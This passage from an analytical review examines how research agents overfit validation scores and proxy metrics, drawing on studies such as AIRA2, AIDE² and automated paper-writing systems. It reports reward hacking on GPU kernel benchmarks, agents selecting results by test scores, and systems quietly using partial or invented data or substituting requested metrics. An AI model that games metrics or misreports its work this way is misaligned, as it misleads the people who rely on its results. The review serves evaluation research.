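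A single fall in the hidden curve isn't strong evidence. The validation curve shows the best score so far, so it can never go down, but the hidden curve shows the test score of whichever submission holds the validation record. If a new record holder is no better than the previous one and only had a luckier validation score, its hidden score will be lower about half the time. Variation in timing could also cause a fall if the score depends on how fast a program runs. It would be more convincing if the hidden curves in many runs stayed below their earlier peaks while validation scores kept rising.

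The mean hidden reward kept increasing during the 24 hours. About 79% of Muse Spark 1.3's runs still improved after the first 12 hours, as did about 76% of the runs by Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6. The agents may have overfitted, but not enough to cancel out their real improvements.

Bespoke Labs also found a correlation of r = −0.26 between a model's average number of submissions per task and its average AUARC on the hidden tests. They conclude that submitting more often isn't enough to get a better result. This is reasonable, but the correlation is very weak evidence about whether more submissions help or hurt. If it covers the nine models they discuss elsewhere, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.5.

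The models also use their submissions differently. Bespoke Labs had a language model classify 200 rounds of work by each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which submitted very often, did nothing more than adjust the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 7% for Claude Fable 5.1. A model that submits many small adjustments could get a low score because it has few good ideas, even if it doesn't overfit. A better test for overfitting would be whether the gap grows with the number of submissions across runs by the same model.

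### A search that fitted six models and missed the seventh

The clearest case of overfitting in these studies comes from a search with very little validation data. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly and cheaply AI agents can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Running a full benchmark of this kind is expensive, so they look for smaller sets of tasks that give nearly the same scores. An appendix describes the search, in which they asked a coding agent to find a better way to choose these tasks.

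The agent received the results of six models on 107 tasks from OSWorld2, a benchmark of long computer tasks. Each method it proposed had to choose 32 of these tasks and predict a model's score on all 107 from its results on those 32. The agent could change how the method chose tasks and how it calculated the prediction.

The researchers tested each method by leave-one-out validation:

1. They fitted the method to the results of five models.
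2. They used it to predict the full score of the sixth and recorded the error.
3. They repeated this until each of the six models had been left out once, then gave the agent the validation error.

They also fitted each method to all six models and used it to predict the score of a seventh. The agent never saw the seventh model's results or the error in predicting its score.

| | Validation error on six models (percentage points) | Error on the seventh model (percentage points) |
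|---|---|---|
| At the start of the search | 2.43 | 3.90 |
| After 34 methods | 0.01 | 4.00 |

By its visible score, the agent had almost solved the problem. By the sealed score, it had made no progress at all.

The agent had to find a method that would work for a new model, but it had only six models to test this on. Each model had results for 107 tasks, or 642 results in total, and adding more tasks would only show in more detail how those six models behave. The brain-activity competition, with its seven people, had the same weakness.

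With so few models, many bad methods can give excellent predictions. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107. A method may also give each chosen task its own weight. Six scores are too few to determine 32 weights, so many sets of weights could match all six scores exactly and still give different predictions for a seventh model.

Leave-one-out validation works well against this kind of overfitting when a single method is chosen in advance, because the method is never fitted to the model it has to predict. Here, the agent saw the error after each attempt and used it to design the next method, so the six models influenced the design even though each was left out of the fitting in turn. This adaptive overfitting occurred even though the agent followed the rules and did what the researchers had asked.

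The seventh model was harder to predict from the start, by about 1.5 points, but this can't easily explain the result. The difference had grown to about 4 points by the end, although the seventh model's results had not changed. One held-out model isn't enough to estimate the typical error on new models, but the apparent progress didn't carry over to this one.

The visible score, an average prediction error of one hundredth of a point, was implausibly low and should also have raised suspicion. An agent's results vary from run to run, and a method that uses only 32 tasks can't predict this variation on the other 75. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from the related benchmark OSWorld, its score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

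Aggarwal and colleagues built their benchmark with their own method instead of the agent's. It chooses tasks so that the pattern of successes and failures across models resembles the pattern on the full set. They also chose their method after several rounds of leave-one-out validation, so their estimates of how well it works for new models may be slightly optimistic too.

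## Experiments that change what the agent can see

To find out whether a different visible score would lead to better work, researchers have to rerun the agent with a different evaluation and keep the language model, tasks and time limit the same.

### Taking the scoring away from the agent

Hambardzumyan and colleagues did this with AIRA2, a research agent that Meta released in March 2026. AIRA2 keeps a population of candidate programs and has eight workers, each with its own GPU. When a worker is free, the system picks one or two high-scoring programs and asks a language-model agent to improve or combine them. The system therefore uses the visible score to choose which programs to build on, as well as which one to submit.

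In earlier systems of this type, the agent split its own training data, scored its own program and reported the result. AIRA2 replaces this with a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. Before the search, the system divides the labeled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for a search set and 10% for a selection set. Every candidate in every run uses the same division.
2. A worker trains on the 80% and hands in its program. The system scores the program on the search set in a separate container. The agent sees the score but never the labels.
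3. After the search, the system submits the candidate that scores best on the selection set, which has played no part in the search.

The procedure has a cost, because nobody retrains the winner on the other 20% of the data.

The experiment used 30 Kaggle competitions from *MLE-bench*, with three 72-hour runs planned for each. The main measure was percentile rank, the agent's position on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place and 0 is last. For comparison, the researchers ran AIRA2 with the older arrangement, in which agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores.

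| | Hidden Consistent Evaluation | Self-reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank after 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Percentile rank after 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| Percentile rank after 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |
| Runs with any medal after 72 hours (%) | 61.1 | 47.5 |
| Runs with a gold medal after 72 hours (%) | 36.7 | 32.7 |

The benefit is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 in the table, but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text. The medal percentages imply 101 runs with self-reported scores and 90 with the new procedure, so the two sets of figures may weight the competitions differently. The standard error of each average is about 4 points, so the benefit is probably real whichever set is right.

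Runs with self-reported scores won almost as many gold medals as the other runs, so their low average probably comes from runs that finished far down the leaderboard. For example, if a quarter of runs fell from the 76th percentile to the bottom, the average would drop by 19 points.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a bug in an agent's program for a competition to predict which of two chatbots a user would prefer. The agent had stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to use numbers. The function then returned an error of exactly 0, the best possible score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would keep the program as its best candidate for the rest of the run. Rare, very large errors like this one make strong selection harmful.

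### Noise or memorization

With self-reported scores, percentile rank hardly changed between 24 and 72 hours. Earlier researchers had seen performance peak and then fall in long runs, and attributed the fall to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that it was caused by evaluation noise rather than by agents memorizing their validation data.

They offer two pieces of evidence against overfitting to the search set, both from the runs with hidden labels. First, when the submission was chosen by its search score, test results kept improving as the run went on, whereas overfitting should have made them steadily worse. Second, choosing by the untouched selection set instead made only a marginal difference. Both methods chose good submissions, since an oracle that chose by test score gained only about 4 more percentile points, some of which would be luck.

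This is good evidence that AIRA2 didn't overfit much to a fixed set of hidden labels in 72 hours, but weaker evidence about why the earlier agents declined. Those agents could see the labels in their validation data, choose how to split it and write the scoring code. The new procedure removed all three abilities at once, so it would have prevented both memorization and noise.

Two further experiments, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not run, could distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the system would keep the same split and still score programs itself, but let agents see the validation labels. A decline in long runs would then point to memorization. In the second, the system would hide the labels but draw a new split for each candidate, so a decline would point to noise.

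The early results give some support to the noise explanation. The new procedure was already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, so slow overfitting during days of search can't account for most of its advantage. But three hours on eight GPUs is as much computing as a full day on one, so some overfitting could have occurred by then. There is also a statistical reason to prefer a fixed split, because similar candidates tested on the same cases share much of their sampling error.

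"Noise" here also covers faults including lucky splits, wrongly extracted scores and bugs. A larger validation set would reduce the effect of lucky splits, but the program with the mismatched labels would still have scored a perfect 0.

### Good candidates and poor choices

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared five methods of organizing an agent's work. The open-weight language model GLM 5.2 had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 29 *MLE-bench* competitions. In four of the methods, the model worked in separate sessions of up to six hours, and each session ended with a submission and a validation score that the model calculated itself. The fifth method, called Malena, was a single 24-hour session.

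The table compares the submission that has the best self-reported validation score to the one an oracle would choose. Each submission is scored by the percentage of human entries it beats.

| Method | What each session starts from | Chosen by validation | Chosen by oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| UCB1 | A good or little-explored version | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
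| Greedy | The version with the best validation score | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | The latest version | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Malena | One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

Best-of-N has the largest selection gap, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 9.6 points. Its best candidates scored 71.0, close to the 71.2 for Malena's, but Best-of-N's submissions scored 5.1 points lower than Malena's. Almost all of Malena's advantage therefore came from better choices of which program to submit rather than from writing better programs.

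The intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same 29 competitions, so they don't show how much the result would change with other tasks.

The selection gap also depends on how much a method's candidates differ, so a large gap doesn't prove that the method's validation scores are unreliable. Picking the second-best candidate can lower the final score much more in Best-of-N, where candidates are independent attempts that may differ greatly, than in Chain, where they are successive versions of one program.

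### Attempts to close the gap

Brilliantov and colleagues tried three changes to Best-of-N, this time with 12 hours per run.

| Version | Chosen by validation | Chosen by oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation guidelines | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The strict guidelines are extra prompt instructions meant to prevent data leakage. The version with them produced the best submissions of the four, but these scored only 1.2 points higher than the unchanged version's, and the intervals overlap widely. The oracle's score fell by 0.4 points, which is too small a change to interpret.

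To create the hidden split, the researchers used *MLE-bench*'s own data-preparation scripts to set aside some of the training data, and hid its labels from the agent. They describe this as an upper limit on what preparing a split in advance can achieve, because someone has to write a suitable script for each competition. The gap shrank by about a point, but the submissions also became about a point worse, perhaps because the models had less data to train on.

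In the shared baseline, one session builds a simple program and a carefully designed validation split, and every later session starts from a copy of that work. The shared baseline had by far the smallest selection gap, but mainly because its best candidates were 4.7 points worse, and its submissions did not improve. A designer who judged the three changes by selection gap alone would choose this one, even though its submissions had the lowest average score.

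Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because independent sessions use different validation methods. Suppose one session tests a medical classifier on new images of patients in its training data and gets 95%, while another tests its own classifier on new patients and gets 90%. The second classifier may be better, but the system compares the two scores as if they came from the same test. Malena avoids this problem if it uses one split throughout.

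If this is right, the gap should grow with the number of validation methods in a run, not just the number of submissions. The researchers say they didn't test this prediction, and their results are mixed. The shared-baseline result fits the hypothesis, but sessions that start from the same program also produce more similar candidates, which would shrink the gap anyway. The hidden split gives every session the same validation data, so it should have removed most of the problem, but the gap fell only from 5.4 to 4.5 points.

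Running three Malena sessions in parallel also gives mixed evidence. On 14 of the competitions, the gap was 2.8 points with one session and 4.0 with three. In a separate set of 12-hour runs with time reminders, it was 4.3 points with one session and 10.6 with three. Three sessions may use three validation methods, but they also produce more submissions and more variety, so the comparison can't separate the explanations.

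### Two answers from the same competitions

Hidden scoring improved AIRA2 by 15 points or more, but the hidden split made Brilliantov and colleagues' submissions slightly worse. How each system uses its scores may explain part of the difference. Best-of-N uses validation scores only for the final choice, so even perfect choices would have gained it 5.4 points. In AIRA2, a false score can also misdirect every later step of the search.

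But Greedy also builds on the program with the best self-reported score, and it did no worse than Chain, which doesn't use the scores until the end (Greedy was 1.5 points ahead, with an interval from −2.3 to 5.2). False scores evidently did not ruin many of Greedy's runs. The two studies used different language models, instructions and search lengths, and any of these differences could have made false scores less common or less damaging.

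Both studies rely on MLE-bench for these results, so where they agree, the finding may be specific to Kaggle competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues also tested their agents on NatureBench, where agents try to improve on results from scientific papers, but they counted only each run's best score there, so those results don't show how well an agent chooses.

### Passing a strategy through a short message

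If an agent has overfitted, its final program should contain details that suit its particular validation cases. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran and colleagues test for such details by checking how much of the agent's work can survive a very short summary. The experiment uses three kinds of agent, all based on Claude Opus:

1. An explorer edits a training program, trains models and queries a validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. It can't see the validation examples.
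2. A compressor reads the explorer's notes and code after the run, then describes a successful strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A reproducer receives that message and the training data, but no validation scores and none of the explorer's code. It writes its own program and trains a model.

The researchers then evaluate the reproducer's model on the validation data. Nothing the explorer learned from those data can reach the reproducer except through the message.

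A short message can convey a surprisingly complete strategy because the reproducer already knows a lot about machine learning. For a sentence-sentiment task, the message consisted of the name of a well-known language model to fine-tune and a few settings, such as the learning rate. For a task that involved training a language model from scratch, it was a string of abbreviations that another specialist might understand.

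The argument for why such a strategy can't overfit much uses the same counting as the proof for the Ladder. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are at most |V|^(B+1) messages of up to B tokens. If the reproducer's random choices are fixed in advance, each message leads to one particular model, whatever the validation data turn out to be. Somebody could therefore list every model that might result before seeing any validation data. The explorer's search can only influence which item on the list gets chosen. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole list shows that, with probability 1 − δ,

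error ≤ √(((B + 1) ln|V| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of validation cases and the error is the difference between the reproducer's validation score and its true score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The guarantee is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 20 percentage points for a 32-token message on 5,000 cases, and 6 points on 50,000. For one model chosen in advance, the errors are 1.9 and 0.6 points. Bertran and colleagues recognize this and treat message length mainly as a practical measure of complexity. The formula also covers only the reproducer's model. A match between the reproducer and the explorer suggests but doesn't prove that the explorer's score is sound.

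### How well the messages worked

The researchers used eight data sets, including census records, images, language modeling and reward modeling, with at least 5,000 validation cases in each. They wrote messages for 41 points at which an explorer had reached a new best score. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score in 38 of the 41 cases. The total was the same with 64 tokens. The failures were on the image data sets ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

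In a separate test on a language model with about 30 unusual design choices, a 16-token message was enough to preserve the result. With 8 tokens, the reproducers did much worse because the message no longer included details such as the batch size.

A tolerance of 5% is generous when scores are already high. On the sentiment data, explorers reached an accuracy of about 94%, so a reproducer could pass with 90%. Reproducers that received no message averaged 91%. They would also have passed on the census data, where they averaged 79% and explorers reached about 82%. The successes on these two data sets, 8 of the 38, are therefore weak evidence about what the messages contained. The result is more convincing on the gene-expression data, where reproducers without a message averaged 62% and explorers reached about 75%.

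The explorers' own scores are more direct evidence about overfitting. On all eight data sets, their validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout set that no agent could query. This agrees with AIRA2's results, even though the two studies used different language models and tasks. In both, the agent saw only a score, not the validation labels.

### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues also limited the explorer's feedback during the search, using the version of the Ladder that reports only whether a new model is the best so far. Over three runs on each data set, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than those with exact scores.

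The one-bit version gives a much tighter guarantee, and it covers the explorer's own model. The researchers set limits of 50 queries and seven improvements before each run. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 queries. By comparison, up to 10^165 different 32-token messages are possible.

For classification, the researchers used an inequality that is more exact than Hoeffding's and gives narrower intervals when accuracy is far from 50%. The table shows the largest error this inequality allows for the final model, with 95% confidence that the bounds hold for every improvement in the run at once.

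| Data set | Validation cases | Final accuracy (%) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (synthetic) | 20,000 | 74.9 | 2.1 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9 | 1.2 |
| Sentence sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9 | 2.5 |

Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the guarantee. For several data sets, the guarantee is precise enough to confirm that the final model is better than the early ones. It couldn't confirm a half-point gain late in a search.

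An agent that receives one-bit feedback can still make its own validation split from the training data and calculate exact scores on it. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which depends only on what the agent learns about the official validation set. It may partly explain why the explorers lost so little when the official score was reduced to one bit.

### Making agents overfit on purpose

The researchers tried to cause overfitting to check that the messages could expose it. They let explorers read the validation examples and told them their only goal was to maximize validation accuracy. On some tasks they also added wrong labels or used far fewer validation examples (only 200 images for CIFAR-10). In 38 of 102 cases, the explorer's validation score was more than 10% better than its holdout score.

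The reproducers, now with 128-token messages, fell more than 5% short of the explorer in all 38 of these cases. They also fell short in 6 of the other 64. An operator could therefore use a failed reproduction as a warning sign without querying the sealed evaluation.

This overfitting was easy to catch because the explorers had trained on the validation examples, which the reproducers didn't have. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect an agent that gained one or two points by honest tuning to a score. The 5% tolerance would probably hide a gain that small.

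A short description also gives little protection when there are few independent validation cases. Aggarwal and colleagues asked a coding agent to select benchmark tasks, but it had only six models to test its methods on. A list of the 32 tasks it chose could fit in about 64 tokens, and a reproducer could copy the list perfectly, including whatever made it suit those six models. With n = 6, the formula allows an error of more than 50 points even for a single method chosen in advance.

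### When the selector sees the test scores

These experiments hide the final test scores from the agent, unlike some systems that write whole research papers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of those systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both produce several versions of an experiment and use an internal reward function to choose which one to report.

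To rule out memorized answers, the researchers invented a task in which a model has to infer a hidden rule about sequences of colored shapes. From each project's log, they took five versions of an experiment that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second set by reversing the order of the test scores and leaving everything else unchanged. A reward function that ignored test scores would choose the same version from both sets.

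The reward functions of both systems had access to the test scores and systematically favored versions that did well on them, even when the training and validation scores were poor. The supposed final metric was therefore in effect a proxy, and the reported test score was prone to upward bias from selection.

The resulting error is smaller on larger test sets. The highest-scoring of five equally good models with 75% accuracy would score about 0.5 points too high on the 10,000 test cases in this experiment, but 2.3 points too high on 500. Choosing by test score may even find a better model than choosing by validation score, since the validation set had only 5,000 cases. But it leaves no unused data to measure how good that model is.

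Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would report whichever metric made them look better. They provided two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colors. They then corrupted some of the test labels so that one metric would come out lower. For example, when some of the most colorful sequences had wrong labels, a simple model scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted metric and 61.6% on the color-weighted one.

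Neither system showed any sign of deliberately picking the higher number. But their choice of metric could depend on which one the instructions mentioned first, and they sometimes replaced the requested metrics with others. Even without any intent to mislead, an agent that changes metrics between experiments can no longer compare its candidates.

In a third test, Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples. A model that had not seen the test labels should score at most about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that it had seen them. They found no such leakage, but both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in their papers.

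Such choices are hard to spot in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a project had one of these faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% when it could also read the logs and code.

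## Proxies built on a different benchmark

In most of the studies so far, the visible and sealed data came from the same source. If the proxy comes from a different benchmark, a candidate can get a perfect score on it and still do badly on the final metric. Adding proxy questions can't raise the correlation above the limit set by the difference between the abilities the two benchmarks test. Few studies have measured both scores for the same candidates in this situation. The most detailed one involves agents that write programs to analyze DNA.

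### Fifteen synthetic cases and 53 real ones

In *The Little Scientist*, a single-author preprint, Smith (2026) had agents write programs that find motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The proxy used 15 synthetic cases. The final metric used real binding regions for 53 proteins and random stretches of the human genome. It is the probability that a program's motif matches a real binding region better than a random stretch, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

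All the agents used the language model GLM-4.7, but Smith divided them into ten groups with different instructions. One group had to follow a full "scientific method", with written hypotheses, numerical predictions and a comparison of each prediction with the result. Another got a minimal prompt containing little more than the problem, a starting program and the agent's last attempt. Each group had ten runs of 15 scored attempts, and some runs continued longer. Smith also collected about 200 one-shot programs, each written by a new agent that never saw a score. Afterwards, he ran the final metric on 256 programs saved from the longer runs and on 197 of the one-shot programs.

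For most of the one-shot programs, the proxy and the final score rose together, but this relationship no longer held above a proxy score of about 0.87. The clearest case is a run called G_5, where the proxy kept improving while the final score went from 0.816 for an early program to 0.844 for one from the middle of the run, then down to 0.699 for a late one. An agent that submitted the late program would have had a selection gap of at least 0.145 and a lower final score than the early program. This was the steepest fall within any run, so it isn't typical.

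The table shows that the highest proxy scores were poor predictors of the final metric. Some of the programs come from evolutionary searches that Smith ran on the same task for comparison.

| Program | Highest proxy score in its run | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Best program from any search | 0.836 | 0.882 |
| Best one-shot program | 0.802 | 0.876 |
| Late program from run G_5 | 1.019 | 0.699 |
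| Last programs from the evolutionary searches | About 1.0 | 0.58 to 0.60, or no motif found |

The best program came from one of three repeated runs with the same setup. The other two runs reached higher proxy scores, up to about 0.92, but their final scores were only 0.805 and 0.702. The three final scores ranked in exactly the reverse order of the proxy scores, which would happen by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the decline can start before 0.87. That threshold is rough because no one-shot program had a proxy score above 0.869. Above that level, Smith could examine only programs from agents that had been working towards the proxy.

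### What went wrong with the proxy

The 15 cases differ from the final metric in being few and synthetic. Smith's earlier work offers some evidence that being synthetic mattered more. While he was developing his method, agents tuned a program called DALE using feedback from 15 real data sets. He then compared DALE with STREME, a standard tool for finding motifs. DALE scored 0.039 higher across all 132 data sets, and 0.040 higher across the 117 that were not used to tune it. Feedback from 15 real data sets was therefore enough to produce a gain that carried over to others.

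That comparison isn't conclusive, because the agents didn't push the score on the real cases close to its maximum. DALE's search stopped improving at about 0.85, and the synthetic proxy was also still useful at that level. In the runs with the minimal prompt, for example, the final score rose from 0.859 to 0.874 in the middle part of the search.

The highest scores also suggest a flaw in the proxy's scoring. A probability can't exceed 1, but two runs reached 1.02. The proxy must therefore include something besides the quality of the motif, possibly the speed bonus that Smith mentions when describing the agents' feedback. One of the two programs found no motifs in real DNA. An ordinary overfitted program would probably find poor motifs rather than none, so this one seems to have depended on some peculiarity of the synthetic cases.

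Smith's first agents worked for 13 days on 12 synthetic cases, and their last 49 runs produced no accepted improvement. He says in one place that this benchmark did not correlate with real performance, and in another that it did, but not enough to guide the search. The second account fits the later results better, because a proxy can separate poor programs from decent ones and still be useless for choosing among the best.

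The proxy also gave a misleading comparison of the agents' two sets of instructions, showing a large difference that disappeared on real DNA. The best proxy score in a run averaged 0.891 with the minimal prompt and 0.803 with the full scientific method. On the final metric, the best program from each group scored 0.874 and 0.877, respectively. These programs were chosen by final score, so they show what each group found, not what its agents would have submitted.

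### The same failure without iteration

The agent in run G_5 may have adapted its program to the 15 cases over many rounds, but choosing by the proxy could lower the final score even without iteration. Smith found this with the one-shot programs, which were written without any scores to adapt to. He repeatedly drew a number of programs at random from a pool, picked the one with the highest proxy score, and looked up its final score. In the larger pool, which had 114 programs, the average final score of the chosen program fell as the number drawn increased.

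This result depends heavily on one program. It had the highest proxy score in that pool, so it wins every draw that includes it, but it did badly on real DNA. A random draw of 15 of the 114 programs includes it 13% of the time, and larger draws include it more often. In the other pool, which had no such program, drawing more programs improved the final score until it leveled off. Smith repeated the draws 5,000 times for each number of programs, which makes the average more precise but doesn't add any more bad programs to the pool.

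Even one bad one-shot program shows that this failure, which works like a rare flaw in the scoring code, can happen without iteration. But iteration probably made it more common and more severe. The one-shot programs never scored above 0.869 on the proxy, while several of the longer searches reached about 1.0, where transfer was worst.

### An agent selected on one benchmark and tested on four

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had more success with a proxy that covers a wider range of tasks. They work at Weco AI, which develops research agents. Their system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code that controls how a research agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits, while the language model stays the same.

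AIDE² works in two loops:

1. In the inner loop, a version of the agent tackles tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of other agents. It uses a public score as its guide, and the system grades its chosen solutions on private data.
2. In the outer loop, a second agent sees these private grades, averaged over all the tasks, and proposes a rewrite of the first agent. The system keeps the rewrite if its grade is higher than that of the best version so far.

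The private grade is sealed from the agent in the inner loop, but it serves as a proxy in the outer loop. In one eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Some of this increase could come from selecting rewrites that scored well by chance, so the researchers tested the agents on four other benchmarks that had not influenced the search.

The table compares the starting agent, the fifth and seventh accepted versions, and an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

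| Benchmark | Starting agent | Fifth accepted version | Seventh accepted version | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| *MLE-bench* (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| *FML-bench* (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

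ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests. Like *MLE-bench* and *FML-bench*, it has tasks similar to those in the selection benchmark, but none that appear in both. The weather task, in which the agent improves the numerical core of a forecasting model, is unlike anything in the selection benchmark. The agents also used a different language model for *FML-bench* and the weather task than during selection.

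The first five rewrites improved the agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the selection benchmark rewarded generally useful skills. The last two rewrites raised the selection grade again, but the agent clearly improved further only on ALE-Bench. On the other benchmarks, the differences between the fifth and seventh versions are no larger than their standard errors.

Part of the increase in the grade could not have carried over. The scoring script for one selection task crashed on all its test cases if a single one failed. The seventh version contains a patch that prevents this, but the patch can't help the agent on benchmarks without that fault. Selection by a benchmark score can also keep code that has no effect. The seventh version has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that was merely lucky, but the rule never changed the agent's choice when the researchers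 replayed it on the held-out runs.

Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from only one run on the other benchmarks, and that run had the most accepted rewrites. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average run might produce smaller gains. The gains also depended on the language model. With Claude Fable 5, the strongest model they tried on *MLE-bench*, the seventh version scored within one standard error of the starting agent.

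### Several proxies at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, studied transfer in automated alignment research, where agents look for ways to make language models behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce, such as deception and caving to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each one, the agents proposed training methods, used them to train a small language model for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

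The researchers first calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then combined these shares by their geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, but its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't get a high score by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

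Each behavior also had a second benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten behaviors, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. If the visible scores were uninformative and each method was equally likely to help or harm, this would happen about once in a thousand times.

For each behavior, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for two further tests. This made the held-out benchmark a selection set, as they acknowledge, so they needed fresh evidence. They ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behavior. They had not used Petri scores to choose any method. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behavior and length of conversation. The benefits also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

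These results show that the gains were real, but they are less informative about how well the proxy worked for choosing among methods. The baseline was an untrained model, which is easy to beat. The agents tried roughly 150 methods in a typical search, and one with a lower visible score may have done much better on the held-out benchmark than the one selected. However, Chen and colleagues report that Petri scores improved as visible scores rose, which suggests that the proxy was useful for more than avoiding bad methods.

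They also tested what happens if agents optimize only one benchmark, and found that the improvement did not generalize. There is a statistical reason to expect several benchmarks to work better. Suppose that each benchmark's results have a correlation of r with the ability that the final metric measures, and that the benchmarks have nothing else in common. If there are k benchmarks with equal weight and no sampling error,

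correlation of their average with the final ability = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) / k)

With r = 0.8, using two benchmarks instead of one raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.88, and using four raises it to 0.94. The gain depends on the benchmarks having different weaknesses. Four tests that all reward the same irrelevant habit would be little better than one, which may be why Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks from different sources. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the agents had to resist three kinds of attack.

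### Fast kernels that slow down in use

A proxy can also measure a component while the final metric measures the system that contains it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agents tried to speed up kernels from KernelBench, a benchmark that times each kernel by itself on a fixed input. The researchers then put the finished kernels into the training code of three types of neural network and measured how much of the speed-up remained. The design follows that of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which used larger programming tasks.

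The paper covers 38 combinations of kernel and training code. It counts a combination as reward hacking, its term for a proxy gain without a matching real gain, if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed during training or lost more than half of its speed-up.

| Agent | Combinations counted as reward hacking | Approximate number out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
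| Fifth accepted version | 39% | 15 |
| Seventh accepted version | 32% | 12 |
| Engineers' agent | 39% | 15 |

The isolated timing misled even the best agent in almost a third of cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but 38 combinations are too few to distinguish the seventh version from the engineers' agent.

Srikanth and colleagues present the decline as a change in behavior that their selection process did not target. But the rate can also fall because agents speed up fewer kernels. A kernel that is no faster in isolation can't count as reward hacking, so an agent that sped up nothing would have a rate of zero. The percentages don't show whether the later agents produced more kernels that were useful in training or just fewer that were faster in isolation.

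The term "reward hacking" may be too strong for many of these cases. A kernel written in good faith for the test input can still slow down on inputs of another size. The result also depends on which time the researchers measured during training. If a kernel accounts for 10% of a training step and becomes twice as fast, the whole step becomes only about 5% faster, so timing the whole step would class a good kernel as a failure. Timing only the kernel would avoid this problem, but it isn't clear from their description which time they measured.

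### Success rates by type of proxy

AI4AI-Bench has tasks with several kinds of proxy, which might be compared by counting successful submissions. The table uses the final scores that Chi and colleagues report for 29 configurations of model and reasoning effort. It leaves out attempts with no score and doesn't count a submission as successful if its printed score only equals the baseline's.

| Relation of proxy to final metric | Task | Submissions that beat the baseline |
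|---|---|---|
| Different benchmark | Distilling a math model | 5 of 25 |
| Different quantity | Generating molecules | 11 of 25 |
| Subsample | Training a reward model | 8 of 29 |
| Subsample | Averaging image classifiers | 28 of 28 |
| Probably a subsample | Fine-tuning a coding model | 2 of 28 |
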